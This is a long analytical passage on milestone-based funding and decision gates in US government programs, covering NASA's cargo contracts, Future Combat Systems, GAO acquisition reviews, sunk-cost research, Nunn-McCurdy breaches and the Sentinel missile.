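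In 2006, with the shuttle close to retirement, NASA signed agreements with two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, to develop vehicles that could carry cargo to the space station. Each agreement listed milestones, such as design reviews, engine tests and demonstration flights, with a fixed payment for each. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves and would own the vehicles.

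Suppose a company expects a vehicle to cost $100 million and splits the work into five equal steps, but each step costs $30 million instead of $20 million. Under a contract that reimburses costs, NASA pays $150 million plus the fee. Under an agreement with five payments of $20 million, NASA pays $100 million and the company loses $50 million. If the company gives up halfway through the third step, it has spent $75 million. NASA would reimburse all of that under the first contract, but under the second it would pay only $40 million, for the two finished steps.

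Rocketplane Kistler soon missed a milestone that required it to raise private money. In October 2007 NASA ended the agreement, having paid only for the milestones the company had completed. NASA used the unspent money to hold a new competition, and early in 2008 it chose Orbital Sciences as the replacement. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in 2013.

Rocketplane Kistler missed a financing milestone, so NASA never learned whether the company's rocket would have flown, and it may have rejected a sound design. But the criterion was hard to argue about, since a company has either raised the money or not. A failed design review would have led to a longer dispute about whether the problems were serious. The investors' refusal was also a more credible signal than an outside reviewer's doubts, because investors would have been risking their own money.

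Fixed payments do not guarantee a fixed total. Both remaining companies ran years late, and NASA later added milestones, with more money, to reduce the risk of the demonstration flights. A company also has an incentive to negotiate large payments for early milestones it is sure to meet, such as a planning review. NASA would then have paid for most of the program before anyone had tested the hard parts. To prevent this, the agency has to tie much of the money to the tests most likely to fail.

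The method also needs companies that can afford to wait for payment. A university laboratory can't pay its researchers for two years in the hope of passing a test, and a small firm may not find investors for a product that only the government will buy. ARPA-E has a milder form of the problem because it normally requires teams to pay part of the cost, usually 5 to 20%. Some people told the National Academies that the requirement kept small companies and national laboratories away, and former program directors disagreed about whether it was worthwhile.

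Starliner, which Boeing also built for a fixed price, shows another limit of milestone payments. Boeing had to absorb the cost of its delays, which protected the government's money better than a reimbursement contract would have. The fixed price did not give the astronauts similar protection, because a payment milestone is only as good as the test that triggers it, and their safety depended on what NASA accepted as proof that the thrusters worked.

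### A small grant followed by a larger one

The Department of Energy funds small companies in two phases, much as NASA does. *Financing Innovation* (2017), by the economist Sabrina Howell, examines the results. The first grant was $150,000, and companies that won it could then compete for a second grant of $1 million.

Companies that win grants are probably better than those that don't, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the money. To avoid this problem, Howell used department officials' rankings of the applicants in each competition. The budget determined how far down the list the awards went. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally promising, so a large difference in their later results is probably due to the grant.

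The first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also increased the company's patents and revenue, with the largest effects for companies that had the most trouble raising money. The second grant, more than six times as large, had no measurable effect on venture capital and only modest effects on patents.

Howell's evidence suggests that the first grant succeeded because companies used the money to build prototypes, which showed investors something they could not see before. There was less support for the other explanation Howell considered, that investors took the award as a sign of expert approval. The grant worked like the seismic test in the earlier oil example, and private investors could pay for the drilling.

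That also helps explain why the second grant did so little. Some of the companies that did best with their prototypes had already found investors and did not apply for it, so the applicants were a weaker group. This part of the result may not carry over to fields where the government is the only customer, as with a missile seeker, because a successful prototype there attracts no private money. Venture capital also measures only what investors expect, and a company can raise it and still fail.

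The study suggests that a government may learn most of what it wants to know about whether an idea works from a $150,000 prototype, and should have a specific reason before paying several times more for the next step. The study doesn't test whether the gate between the two grants picked the right companies.

### Which designs stopped weak projects cheaply

Rejecting a project costs an agency least before it has paid anything, and ARPA-E rejects most applicants at that stage. It received 10,227 short concept papers up to the end of 2015, encouraged 19% of the applicants to write a full proposal, and chose about 5%. But a proposal contains little evidence. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that directors chose about half of the funded projects despite low scores from outside reviewers. These projects did as well as the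 rest on short-term measures. Reviewers' scores therefore seem to be a weak predictor of success among funded projects, although nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done.

Small first contracts, the next step, cost more than reading a proposal, but they produce evidence a proposal can't contain, such as a prototype or a detailed engineering plan. ARPA-E's projects are small enough that ending one late still costs little. If it had paid the full average award to all 25 projects it ended early, it would have spent about $58 million, less than DARPA spent on Liberty Lifter alone.

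Canceling Liberty Lifter was still fairly cheap for an aircraft program because DARPA had not yet paid to build an aircraft. Canceling it a few months earlier, before the $25 million order, would have cost less. When DARPA dropped General Atomics in 2024, it could continue with Aurora, but Aurora was then the only team left, so dropping it meant ending the program.

Rocketplane Kistler was easier to stop because NASA had another company at work, the criterion was clear, and NASA had not paid for unfinished work. NASA could also give the remaining money to a competitor, so the cargo program kept its budget. Many government programs cannot redirect money this way. If unspent money goes back to headquarters, a manager has a reason to decide that a struggling team deserves another phase.

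QBI has some of these advantages. One company's result doesn't affect the others' contracts, and DARPA learned a good deal from the first two stages for a small part of the possible cost. In Stage C it will have to judge six companies that may each receive up to $300 million and can use a favorable verdict to attract investors and customers. The companies know far more about their machines than the government does, so DARPA's ability to stop funding a weak company will depend on how much of the hardware its reviewers can test themselves.

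## How gates loosen over time

A payment tied to a test protects the government only while the test stays hard to pass. Officials can lower the target, accept a plan in place of a result, or pay for the next stage before the result arrives. Gate inflation occurs when such changes accumulate until passing a gate means less than it used to, much as grade inflation makes a school certificate a weaker guide to a student's ability. Gate inflation raises the false pass rate in the gate formulas.

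Criteria can change without becoming looser. A manager may move a milestone because a supplier's factory burned down, or replace a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. Loosening is hard to spot because each change usually comes with a sensible explanation, and few people compare the latest criteria with the original ones.

### Future Combat Systems

The Army's Future Combat Systems loosened its gates in several ways at once. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a history the Army commissioned, calls it the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with 18 new systems, including armored vehicles, robots, drones and sensors, linked by a wireless network. The vehicles had to be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane, so they could not carry heavy armor, and their crews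 would survive mainly by finding and hitting the enemy first.

Under the first plan, DARPA and the Army would work on the technology for about six years and reach Milestone B in 2006. In September 2001, Army planners proposed moving Milestone B up to 2003 so that the first unit could be ready by 2010. At the review in May 2003, only seven of the 31 critical technologies had reached level 6, the minimum under Pentagon policy.

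The program got around the minimum by accepting forecasts. GAO told Congress in 2004 that a technology qualified if it had reached level 6 or if the Army expected it to before a design review planned for July 2006. The Army estimated that 95% would be ready by then. Forecasts are a weaker check than tests because people who want a program to go ahead rarely predict failure. In 2009, according to RAND, independent reviewers still rated two of the radios meant to carry the network at level 5.

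The approval also came with conditions. The Pentagon's research office concurred "with caution" and asked for plans to reduce the risks of the other 24 technologies. Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, signed the Milestone B decision after a meeting of the Pentagon's acquisition board, according to Nextgov's *Future Combat pushed to next decade* (2003). He ordered a full review for November 2004. By then the Army was restructuring the program, and the review slipped to June 2005. Officials told RAND that they considered the review unimportant because the real decision had already been made, and it did not reassess the immature technologies. Conditions like these have force only if failing them would reopen the decision, and by 2005 the program had been in full development for two years.

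Next the Army set a new baseline, and two years later it changed the plan again.

| | 2003 baseline | 2005 baseline | 2007 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems included | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Estimated cost, in 2003 dollars | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion | $113.2 billion |
| First unit ready for use | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |
| Brigades equipped per year | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The cost estimate rose by 54% between 2003 and 2005. The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a program's unit cost rises too far above its baseline, but this increase did not count as a breach because the Army had set a new baseline. The new baseline also reduced the measured delay. The date in the 2007 plan was eight months later than in the 2005 baseline, but four years and eight months later than in the original.

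The program office traced 90 to 95% of the cost increase to the Army's own changes, such as restoring systems it had earlier deferred, and a program that buys more does need a bigger budget. But the number of brigades stayed at 15, so the average cost of equipping each one rose from about $4 billion to about $6 billion. When the Army dropped four systems again in 2007, the total cost fell by only 6%. Readers could have seen these changes easily if each report had printed the 2003 baseline beside the current one.

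Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the end of the program in April 2009, and the Pentagon formally canceled it that June. The program had spent about $14 billion. Parts of it continued under other names, which is probably why some accounts date its end to 2011. Under the original agreement, DARPA and the Army would have decided on full development after spending about $0.9 billion together by the end of 2005, in addition to a larger Army technology budget, and stopping then would have cost far less.

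A stricter gate might not have caught every problem. Combat in Iraq and Afghanistan showed that the tactical intelligence achievable at the time could not replace armor, and readiness levels don't test ideas about how to fight. But RAND also found that the two most important capabilities, flying in a C-130 and real-time intelligence, had the weakest technical basis, so reviewers in 2003 would have had good reason to ask for evidence on those first. GAO had suggested splitting up the program, giving it more time or demonstrating more of the technology first.

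### Late milestones, same delivery date

A program can also appear to be on schedule if its managers delay intermediate steps without changing the delivery date. In 2025 GAO found that six major programs had postponed their first usable capability by at least a year since the previous review. In July 2026 it found only two. But eight others had delayed milestones that must come first, such as operational tests or the full-rate production decision, and GAO doubts that their delivery dates are realistic. The Columbia-class submarine program officially expects to reach its first capability six months late, although it estimates that the lead boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule.

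This habit reduces the evidence available at the gate. If testing starts a year late and the delivery date stays the same, testers and engineers have a year less to find and fix faults. The decision authority then has to choose between approving the system on limited test results and admitting a delay that the schedule doesn't show.

Major programs expect to need just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. That average is probably too low, because it leaves out six programs that have not set a new date, most of them after long delays. The 43 programs that had already delivered took about 11 years on average, while 17 that had not yet delivered expected to take more than 12. Those estimates tend to grow. According to GAO, 24 of the 30 programs without a first capability in the 2025 review had already postponed it since their first full estimate.

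### Buying before the tests end

Concurrency means starting production while still developing and testing the design. The F-35 fighter is the best-known case. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Pentagon finished the jet's original development program in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over the original planned cost. It approved full-rate production that same month, after nearly 1,000 deliveries.

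Concurrency makes defects discovered late more expensive to fix. If a test reveals a crack that costs $2 million per aircraft to repair, the total is $20 million with ten aircraft built and $2 billion with 1,000 built. An official who receives the test report after 1,000 aircraft are built has a much stronger reason to call the crack minor.

Some overlap between testing and production makes sense. Testers need a few production aircraft to run realistic tests, and a factory that waits for every result may lose its skilled workers. An air force with worn-out jets may prefer a new one with known faults to none. Those reasons can justify dozens of early aircraft, but they get weaker as the number approaches 1,000, because by then little is left to decide at the production gate.

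The Army planned to decide on production of Future Combat Systems in 2008, before first demonstrating all the parts working together in early 2010. GAO noted that the Army meant to go ahead with production even if some parts weren't ready. Two current examples are smaller. Army Times reported in July 2026 that the Air Force intends to start producing a new radar for its B-52 bombers with "very little development flight testing completed." The Army has bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that fell short of soldiers' needs, and most of them are going into storage, according to GAO.

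### The route that skips Milestone B

Since 2018 the Pentagon has sent many of its expensive projects through the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway meant to produce a working prototype or put a weapon in the field within five years. By law these projects don't count as major defense acquisition programs, whatever they cost, so the Milestone B rules don't apply to them. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 largest.

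GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered the pathway with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. Of eight current programs whose technologies it examined, seven still had immature ones. GAO normally counts a technology as mature only at readiness level 7 or above, so some of the 18 may have met the Pentagon's usual minimum of level 6. But some technologies were at level 3 or 4, and the programs GAO reviewed generally started at about level 5 or lower.

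Eleven programs started without naming any critical technologies, so reviewers had none to rate. One was the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle. The Army put it on the pathway in 2018 and identified its critical technologies only seven years later, when several turned out to be immature. The Pentagon counts the vehicle's five-year limit from 2021, when the Army first committed money to it.

Starting early has not made these programs fast. In 2025 GAO reviewed seven that had entered the pathway with immature technologies and found that none was ready for production or fielding when it left. The program to replace the B-52's engines has moved to the traditional pathway, and its first capability is expected 14 years after the program began. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," said Shelby Oakley, the GAO director in charge of the review, according to Army Times.

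The F-15EX fighter started with its critical technologies at technology readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. Comparing it with a hypersonic missile overstates the advantage of mature technology, because the F-15EX is an updated version of a jet that has flown for decades and was always going to be easier to build.

The Pentagon's policy is unclear because the rapid pathway is not for programs that mainly develop technology, yet a program may use it to mature a capability before moving to another pathway. GAO concedes that programs lack a good alternative for this work. Programs on the traditional route do it between Milestones A and B, under exit criteria, while those on the rapid pathway do much the same work without such criteria. In 2026, GAO recommended that programs start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the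 Pentagon agreed.

### Who gains from a loose gate

Approval gives the sponsor, usually a military service, security for its program. Army officials admitted to GAO that Future Combat Systems was not ready for full development in 2003, but thought approval was necessary to create "irreversible momentum." They wanted to change the Army's culture and feared that a program still in the laboratory would not achieve that. They also thought the risks were manageable. But irreversible momentum defeats the purpose of a gate, which is to let somebody reverse course.

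A contractor can gain work when a program passes a gate and also supply some of the evidence used to judge whether it should pass. In March 2002 the government hired Boeing, teamed with the engineering firm SAIC, to lead the design of Future Combat Systems. The $154 million agreement allowed the government to keep Boeing on for full development without a new competition if the program passed Milestone B. According to RAND, Boeing and the Army's program office supplied the data that independent reviewers used to rate the program's technologies.

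A contractor can benefit even when a program goes badly. GAO found that the F-35 program paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, though the contractor could earn part of a fee on aircraft up to 60 days late. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six new frigates before it had finished the basic design, then canceled four of them in November 2025. Navy officials told GAO they would spend $2 billion on finding other work for the shipyard and on its workforce.

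Officials also have reasons to approve programs. In the Pentagon's budget system, a program that doesn't commit its money quickly may lose it to another program, and GAO says that success is too often measured by money spent. An official who signs a contract on schedule gets credit that year, while the consequences of a premature approval may take a decade to appear. By August 2003, three months after signing the Milestone B decision, Aldridge had left his post, and the Army also had a new chief of staff.

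Gates can loosen even when all of these people believe in the program and act in good faith. The person who would be harmed by a false pass, a soldier in 2015 with an unreliable vehicle, does not take part in the review.

### The case against milestones

GAO still wants the Pentagon to wait for mature technology, but it now argues that the traditional sequence of milestones is part of the problem. The department fixes a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule before detailed design begins, then spends a decade measuring the program against them. A program can meet all of them and still deliver something that users no longer want. If Future Combat Systems had met all its requirements, the Army would have had lightly armored vehicles in wars where roadside bombs were a major threat.

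Milestones also fail to stop many bad programs. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before terminating it in April 2026. GAO says such programs get through early reviews on "paperwork and promises." When a review comes once every few years and billions of dollars depend on it, the official in charge has a strong incentive to approve the program and hope it works out. While troops wait for new equipment, they use older equipment, and the Air Force pays to keep tankers flying after 40 or 50 years because their replacements are late.

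GAO recommends iterative development, a method it found at 14 leading companies. A company works in repeated rounds of design, testing and production instead of fixing the whole design at the start. It first aims for a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers would find useful, and postpones any technology that isn't ready. At least every six months, managers ask whether the product is still worth the money, given what users need and what the latest version can do. They hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design.

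Reviewers would decide whether to stop a 12-year program on this plan 24 times instead of three or four. The number of reviews probably matters less than what the reviewers see. If a few stopping points are nearly as good as many, as Weitzman and colleagues suspected, reviewing a document every six months would mostly produce more documents. Progress is much harder to exaggerate when users have a working version than when reviewers have only a document.

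The Army's Stryker shows that a program can move fast without relying on immature technology. It began at about the same time as Future Combat Systems, as a stopgap until that program's vehicles arrived. The Army chose an existing Canadian armored vehicle, had a contractor working by November 2000, and had a Stryker brigade in Iraq by late 2003, according to RAND.

Defenders of the rapid pathway can also say that prototypes are supposed to fail sometimes. The Navy ended work on a hypersonic anti-ship missile early, without fielding it. If the prototype showed that the missile would be too hard or too expensive to build, the pathway worked as intended. DARPA would also look like a failure if judged only by the programs that field something. This is a good defense of programs that stop, but a much weaker one of programs that reach the end of the pathway with immature technology and then continue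 elsewhere.

The Pentagon and Congress have adopted much of this thinking. Under the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025, the department will manage related weapons as a portfolio instead of program by program and fit test plans to the size and type of program. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 creates portfolio acquisition executives, who control the plans and budgets of a group of programs. These executives must use iterative development and may change or end work on a capability.

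### How to tell reform from inflation

A faster route is a reform if it still requires evidence that could stop the program. To apply that test, an outsider needs to know which result would end the program or hold it back, whether that result will arrive before most of the money is spent, and whether somebody has the power and a reason to act on it.

The rapid pathway has mostly failed this test so far. Its five-year limit doesn't necessarily end a program, because one that runs out of time can move to another pathway, as the B-52 engine program did. The 11 programs that named no critical technologies had no technical target that they could fail to meet.

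Iterative development works as a gate in the form GAO describes, because each round produces a working version that users can reject, and the largest payments come only after the design is validated. But few Pentagon programs use that form. Of the 48 programs GAO surveyed, only 16 had or planned a minimum viable product that met GAO's standard. Almost all, 45, said they collected or would collect users' opinions, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement to keep users involved. Among the largest rapid-pathway programs, 14 of 23 did not intend to build a minimum viable product. A program that drops the milestones without building early versions loses the evidence the milestones provided and does not replace it.

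The new reforms could tighten some gates and loosen others. The strategy calls for technology maturation plans and lists of critical technologies on the rapid pathway, which would fix the worst gap if the department made them mandatory, but it describes them as a guide and an oversight mechanism. It also suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could look only at how the parts work together, which is too lax unless each part is already mature. The new executives may have a better reason to stop a weak program, because they can hope to spend the money on another one in the same portfolio. Yet Congress has also dropped the requirement to certify technology at Milestone B and allowed some programs to skip the initial operational test. The executives will therefore have more power to stop a program but fewer required results on which to base that decision.

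Comparing the outcomes of programs approved under the new and older rules is a better way to tell whether the gates have become too loose than counting cancellations, because the department may cancel very few programs simply because they are all good. If more programs pass and they are no cheaper, faster or more reliable than the earlier ones, the standard has probably dropped. In June 2026 GAO said it was too soon to see results from the reforms. The department could make the comparison possible by publishing each program's original criteria, every later change to them, and the evidence its executive had at each review.

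## Why programs continue after bad results

An official may approve a project's next stage even after it misses a strict standard. The official may be trying to recover money already spent, which is a mistake because that money is gone either way. Or finishing may cost less than the result is worth, in which case continuing is right. Psychologists have studied the sunk-cost mistake since the 1970s, and Congress has passed laws that make officials reconsider projects with large cost overruns.

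### Experiments on sunk costs

In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied organizations at the University of Illinois, asked 240 business students to play a company's vice president of finance. The company had $10 million in research and development money to give to one of two divisions. Half of the students picked the division themselves, and the other half read that an earlier executive had picked it. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly. Every student then split another $20 million between the two divisions.

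Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division an average of $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing choice to justify having made it.

In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether having already spent money on a project makes people more likely to continue it. They asked 48 people to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was much faster and cheaper to run. Forty-one people (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research money to finish. Another 60 people read about a company that faced the same rival but had not started on a plane and had $1 million of research money left. Ten of them (17%)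 said they would spend the $1 million on building one.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. A university theater sold season tickets for $15, and randomly chosen buyers got a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price went to 4.1 of the five plays on average, while both discount groups went to about 3.3. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

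They also found that people who read that the company had already invested in the plane thought it more likely to succeed. An official using the gate formulas may therefore make the sunk-cost error without mentioning the money spent, by overestimating p, the chance that the technology works.

In the airplane question, the company that has spent the most is also the closest to finishing, and its last $1 million buys a complete plane. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the money spent and the share of work completed separately. People were more willing to continue when the project was nearly done, but the amount already spent made no difference. Evidence on personal responsibility is mixed. Arkes and Blumer found no consistent difference between people who had made the first decision and people who had inherited it. In other experiments, people who had to account for their choices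 were less likely to make the sunk-cost error.

Studies outside the laboratory also disagree. In a Dutch experiment, university students got random discounts on extra tutoring, and those who paid more did not attend more. But Staw and a colleague found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after accounting for how well the players performed. A reanalysis found a weaker effect.

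The error is probably real, but smaller and less consistent than the 85% suggests. These studies cannot show how much of a weapon program's survival it explains, because many officials support a program and some of their reasons may be good.

### Remaining cost and remaining value

Suppose the Army has spent $3 billion on a new radar, which was the full planned price, and needs $2 billion more to finish it. The finished radar would be worth $2.5 billion. If the Army stops, it will owe its contractors $300 million for ending their contracts early. It could also upgrade its old radar for $600 million, and the upgraded radar would be worth $1.5 billion.

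| Choice | Further cost | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish, at the current estimate | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Finish, if the remaining work runs 30% over | $2.6 billion | $2.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Stop and buy nothing | $0.3 billion | 0 | −$0.3 billion |
| Stop and upgrade the old radar | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion | +$0.6 billion |

The table leaves out the $3 billion already spent. The Army should finish the radar if there is no upgrade, even though it would pay $5 billion in total for something worth half that, but it should stop if the upgrade is available. The advantage of stopping is small at the current cost estimate and large if costs keep rising.

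A program that has already missed its estimates will probably miss the next one, so the second row of the table may be a better guide than the first. An official who ignores sunk costs but accepts the program office's new estimate overlooks the evidence from past overruns.

A low remaining cost is a good reason to continue almost any project near its end, even one that nobody would start today. Sponsors therefore have a reason to spend quickly. The Army officials who wanted "irreversible momentum" for Future Combat Systems were, in effect, trying to reach the point where finishing would be the sensible choice.

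The lack of a substitute is another good reason to continue, as the table shows, but only if somebody has looked for one. Officials also argue that stopping would put a supplier out of business, which can be true of a shipyard or a rocket motor maker that the government will need again. The table should include that loss as a cost of stopping, with a dollar amount, such as the $2 billion that the Navy planned to spend on its frigate shipyard.

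The same arithmetic applies to projects that agencies do stop. Since 2015 the Navy has spent about $3.7 billion modernizing seven cruisers. It spent $1.84 billion of that on four ships that it retired before they deployed again, and GAO calls that spending waste. The money was lost, but retiring the ships was still the right choice if a few more years of service were worth less than the remaining work would have cost.

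### The Nunn-McCurdy law

Congress requires this kind of reckoning by law for the Pentagon's major programs. The Nunn-McCurdy law, which dates from the early 1980s, covers growth in unit cost, meaning a program's cost divided by the number of units it buys. Under the rules in force when the Sentinel missile program broke the limit in 2024, growth of 15% over the current baseline, or 30% over the original one, was a "significant" breach, and the Pentagon had to notify Congress. Growth of 25% over the current baseline, or 50% over the original, was a "critical" breach. Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in 2006, which made it harder to hide growth by resetting the current baseline.

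After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must presume that the program will end. To save it, the secretary has to certify to Congress that:

- the program is essential to national security
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at a lower cost
- the Pentagon's independent cost office considers the new estimate reasonable
- the program is a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it
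- its managers are able to control further cost growth

If the secretary certifies the program, the Pentagon must restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval, so the program has to pass that gate again.

These are good questions because they all concern the future and none allows the secretary to cite money already spent. But the secretary leads the department that wants the weapon, and most of the answers depend on judgment.

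The Pentagon rarely refuses to certify a program after a critical cost breach. It refused in 2008, when it ended the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. In 2009 Robert Gates canceled a new presidential helicopter through the budget after a critical breach, so counting only refusals would miss some cancellations.

A study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, gives an indirect count of programs that continued after bad results. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) includes cost data on 176 major programs. In 50 of them, unit cost had grown by at least 50% after adjusting for changes in the number of units. The Pentagon canceled ten of those 50 and kept 40. The researchers could not estimate cost growth for another 28 canceled programs. Even if unit cost had grown by at least 50% in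 all 28, the Pentagon would have kept just over half of the programs with such growth.

Many of the programs began before Congress adopted the 50% test, so these are not legal breaches. The study doesn't show how many of the ten ended because of their costs. Still, a program whose unit cost grew by half had at least an even chance of surviving, and probably a much better one.

### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile will replace the Minuteman III, the land-based part of the US nuclear force. The Pentagon approved it for full development in September 2020, at an expected cost of about $77.7 billion. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach.

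That July, William LaPlante, then the under secretary for acquisition, certified that the Sentinel program was essential and could continue. The new estimate was $140.9 billion, 81% above the original, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. LaPlante also withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring.

Officials say the missile itself did not cause the overrun. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman's infrastructure, but found many of the silos and other structures too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build new silos instead, and it now plans 450, as Hadley reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). Reviewers who checked only the missile's technological readiness in 2020 could not have found this problem. GAO says several parts of the missile have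 since had trouble in ground tests, which could raise costs further.

The Pentagon decided that Sentinel was too important to national security to cancel, according to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. Money already spent was not part of the official case for continuing. The weaker part of that case is the claim that there was no cheaper alternative. In September 2025 GAO reported that the Air Force was considering ways to keep the Minuteman III in service until as late as 2050, according to TWZ's *Troubled Sentinel ICBM Program Still Being Restructured*. Steve Fetter, a scholar of nuclear policy, argued in 2019 that a new missile was unnecessary, and he revisits that argument in *Forced Into the Right Decision?* (2026).

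Keeping the old Minuteman missile also has costs, because its silos are wearing out and it would still need replacing one day. But a missile that can serve another 20 years gives the Pentagon time to finish designing the new silos before it commits to the whole program. Whether it should have used that time depends on how the cost of extending the Minuteman compares with Sentinel's, which the Pentagon would have needed to work out at certification.

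On December 5, 2026, an official said that the Sentinel missile program was close to passing Milestone B again, according to Wolfe's *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*. The Air Force had first expected the new decision in 2027, then moved it up to the end of 2026. It expects the first missiles to be ready for use in the early 2030s.

The evidence for the second approval has gaps in the same place as the first. According to GAO, in early 2026:

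- four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature
- engineers had written about 18% of the software
- designers were still working on the silo and the launch control center

The first five test flights will launch from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and the first launch from a silo will follow in the spring of 2030. In October 2026 the Air Force began a new environmental review because up to 120 silos could go on land it doesn't own. It has also built a full-scale prototype silo, which provides the most relevant evidence it could collect, since silos caused the breach.

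The cost figure is also uncertain. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Air Force officials were treating $141 billion as a "cap," but that estimate predates the decision to build 450 new silos. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new figures were still not ready in September 2026. A cap would work as a stopping rule only if the Air Force had said what it would do when costs reached it.

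### NASA's triggers and Orion

A similar law covers NASA's major projects, with lower thresholds. When a project's development cost is likely to grow by 15%, or a major milestone is likely to slip by six months, NASA must report to Congress and revise its plan. If the cost grows by more than 30%, NASA must set a new baseline and, after a set period, stop spending on the project unless Congress reauthorizes it.

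The 30% rule is stricter on paper than Nunn-McCurdy, because a NASA project needs Congress to act, while a Pentagon program can continue if the secretary signs a certification. In practice, Congress will authorize a project it wants. Orion cost about $3.5 billion more to develop than its baseline of $6.8 billion, an overrun of 51%. That was nearly three-quarters of the 2026 total overrun for NASA's major projects in development. Now that Orion has flown a crew, it leaves GAO's list of those projects, so next year's total will fall sharply even if no other project improves.

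NASA did stop other projects in early 2026, although their overruns were much smaller. It dropped an upgraded Moon rocket, which had a $229 million overrun for the year, and halted work on a launch tower and a small space station in lunar orbit, neither of which had reported a significant overrun. GAO calculated that the tower could have gone more than $100 million over its baseline. NASA said it stopped the projects because of its new plans for the Moon and the projects' schedule problems.

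Whether NASA could do without a project mattered more than the size of its overrun. NASA could standardize on the simpler rocket it already had, so the next missions did not need the upgrade or its tower. But it had no other capsule that could bring a crew back from the Moon. Sunk costs had little to do with the difference in treatment.

### Cancellations follow the budget

The Institute for Defense Analyses study found a similar pattern at the Pentagon. It followed 278 programs that passed Milestone B or its predecessor between 1970 and 2007. By late 2012 the government had canceled 53 of them, half within 4.3 years of passing that milestone. Of the 53, 45 were still in development when they were canceled, and only one had reached full-rate production. This fits the fact that programs get harder to cancel as they near completion, for good reasons as well as bad ones, since less money is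 needed to finish them.

McNicol and colleagues then compared cancellations with the defense budget and with the system of acquisition reviews, which divided the years from 1970 to 2012 into five periods. The number of cancellations per year depended strongly on the budget and little on the review system. In the 12 years when procurement funding was falling steeply, the government canceled 33 programs, nearly three a year. In the other 31 years, it canceled 20.

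An earlier paper by McNicol and Wu, which the study summarizes, reached the same conclusion about cost growth. Among programs that went into production, costs grew much more if the program had entered full development when money was tight. A plausible reason is that a military service competing for scarce money has to promise a low price. Successive reforms of the acquisition rules had no statistically significant effect on cost growth.

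If the Pentagon rewrote its review process four times and neither costs nor cancellations changed much, a fifth rewrite may not help. That record casts doubt on the view that better gates lead to better programs. McNicol and colleagues argue that reformers have paid too much attention to rules and too little to the mismatch between the weapons programs the Pentagon starts and the money it will later have for them.

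The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the rules, though, because only 15 to 91 programs entered full development in each period. Its first comparison of rising and falling budgets was borderline (p = 0.063). The result became clearer after the researchers moved 1970–1975 and 1994–1998 out of the falling group. They did this because the early cuts fell mostly on munitions and replacement aircraft and the later ones were slight, but they made the change after seeing the data.

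All five periods also had a review before full development, so the study compares versions of a gate and can't show what would happen without one. It also doesn't measure how strictly officials applied the rules. GAO compared programs with mature and immature technology using the evidence they actually had, and found large differences in cost, though other factors may explain part of them. Both findings can be right if new rules seldom changed what a program had to prove. In 2003, the Army got Future Combat Systems through review by counting forecasts as results, even though the rule required mature technology.

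One exception in the data suggests that gates can work when officials use their power. Between 2001 and 2008, while its budget was stable or rising, the Pentagon canceled ten programs, or 1.3 a year, compared with 0.5 or fewer a year in earlier periods of stable or rising budgets. Senior acquisition officials initiated four of those cancellations, compared with two of 25 in the previous 15 years. According to the paper, these officials had gained authority and were overseeing programs more actively. However, about 30% of the programs approved in the later part of the period were eventually canceled too, so the officials were better at ending old programs than at refusing new ones.

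A cancellation does not always mean that a gate failed. The end of the Cold War removed the need for some missiles that had been sound projects when the Pentagon approved them. Other programs were far behind schedule and had repeated technical problems, so a tighter budget affected only when they ended. The Pentagon should never have started a third group of programs, because it could have foreseen that it would not have the money to finish them. The useful gate for those programs is one that compares all of the Pentagon's plans with its likely future budgets.

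### Remedies

Staw's experiment suggests having a different official decide each gate, since people defend their own choices. The best field evidence is a nine-year study of 132 California banks, in which Staw and colleagues found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Similarly, DARPA ended Liberty Lifter a month after a new director arrived, and NASA stopped its three Moon projects within a few months of getting a new administrator.

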